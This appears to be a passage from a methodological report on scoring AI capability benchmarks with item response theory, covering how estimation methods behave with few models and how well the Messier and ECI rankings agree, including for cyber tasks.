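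The neural method comes from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues checked whether each method could finish at all, how well it handled larger tables, and how well it predicted scores and recovered rankings and task properties.

They found that classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that do scale can give unreliable rankings and task parameters when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a large benchmark and few models therefore has no method that is safe to use by default. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with py-irt, a popular program that uses variational inference. In the paper's simulations, py-irt was so much less accurate than the other methods that the researchers dropped it from their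 work on real benchmarks.

The computing problem hardly matters for CAISI's cyber scale. The four benchmarks have 406 tasks, so even a 1PL fitted to all 35 models from the overall fit would have only about 440 unknowns, which the classical methods can handle. The small and uneven set of models is the greater concern. CAISI could address it by stating which method it uses and running the same kind of simulation with its own number of models.

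The choice of estimation method can change the size of the gaps between prompts with little effect on their order. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* fitted the same data by joint and by marginal maximum likelihood. The two rankings of prompt difficulty correlated at 0.994 or higher, but distances between prompts were about a tenth smaller under the joint method in three categories and 8% larger in the fourth. A distance of 400 points under the marginal method could be 350 or 430 under the joint method.

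Some evidence also suggests that a small number of models can be enough to estimate difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted a 1PL to each of 25 benchmarks. For tasks that did not require an agent, they used 12 models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, with up to 32 attempts at each question. After leaving out one model at a time, they concluded that 12 were enough for stable difficulty estimates. Repeated attempts help a great deal by reducing the effect of luck on each model's results, but they can't show how a thirteenth model with different strengths would behave.

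Simulations like those of Jiang and colleagues generate the data from an IRT model, so they test only whether a method can recover the right answer when the basic assumptions hold. Real data that involve several abilities or related tasks could produce larger errors than the simulations show.

### Agreement in rank

Another way to check a scale is to compare it with one built from different data. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) combines public results and new runs into 923,158 records covering 30 benchmarks, 11,891 tasks and 745 agents, where an agent is a model together with the software that runs it. It calculates capability scores from these records, and the resulting ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's. This is good evidence that both scales measure something real, especially since the ECI uses benchmark averages and *Messier* uses the results of individual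 tasks.

Even with a correlation of 0.84, the two scales would put about one pair of models in six in opposite orders if both sets of scores follow bell curves. Most of those pairs will be close in ability, and close pairs, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are often the ones that matter. Agreement is also easier to achieve across a wide range of models, because almost any reasonable test ranks a model from 2026 above one from 2023.

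A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores, but the gaps also matter on an Elo-style scale because they represent odds ratios. If one scale puts four models at 0, 100, 200 and 600 points, and another puts them at 0, 300, 350 and 400, the correlation is 1. But the gap between the top two models is 400 points on the first scale and 50 on the second, which means odds ratios of 10 and 1.3. Doubling every gap on a scale would also leave the correlation unchanged, but it would turn an odds ratio of 10 into 100.

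The scoring rule can also change the gaps on the scale. When Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored results, they found that requiring a model to pass every check could give a success rate near zero even when the model had passed many. A scale built on that rule would show no progress until models began to pass every check, and then it would show a sudden jump.

Messier can't yet provide an independent check on cyber ratings. Its only dedicated cybersecurity benchmark is Cybench, and it includes only 15 of the 40 Cybench tasks, with results for eight agents.
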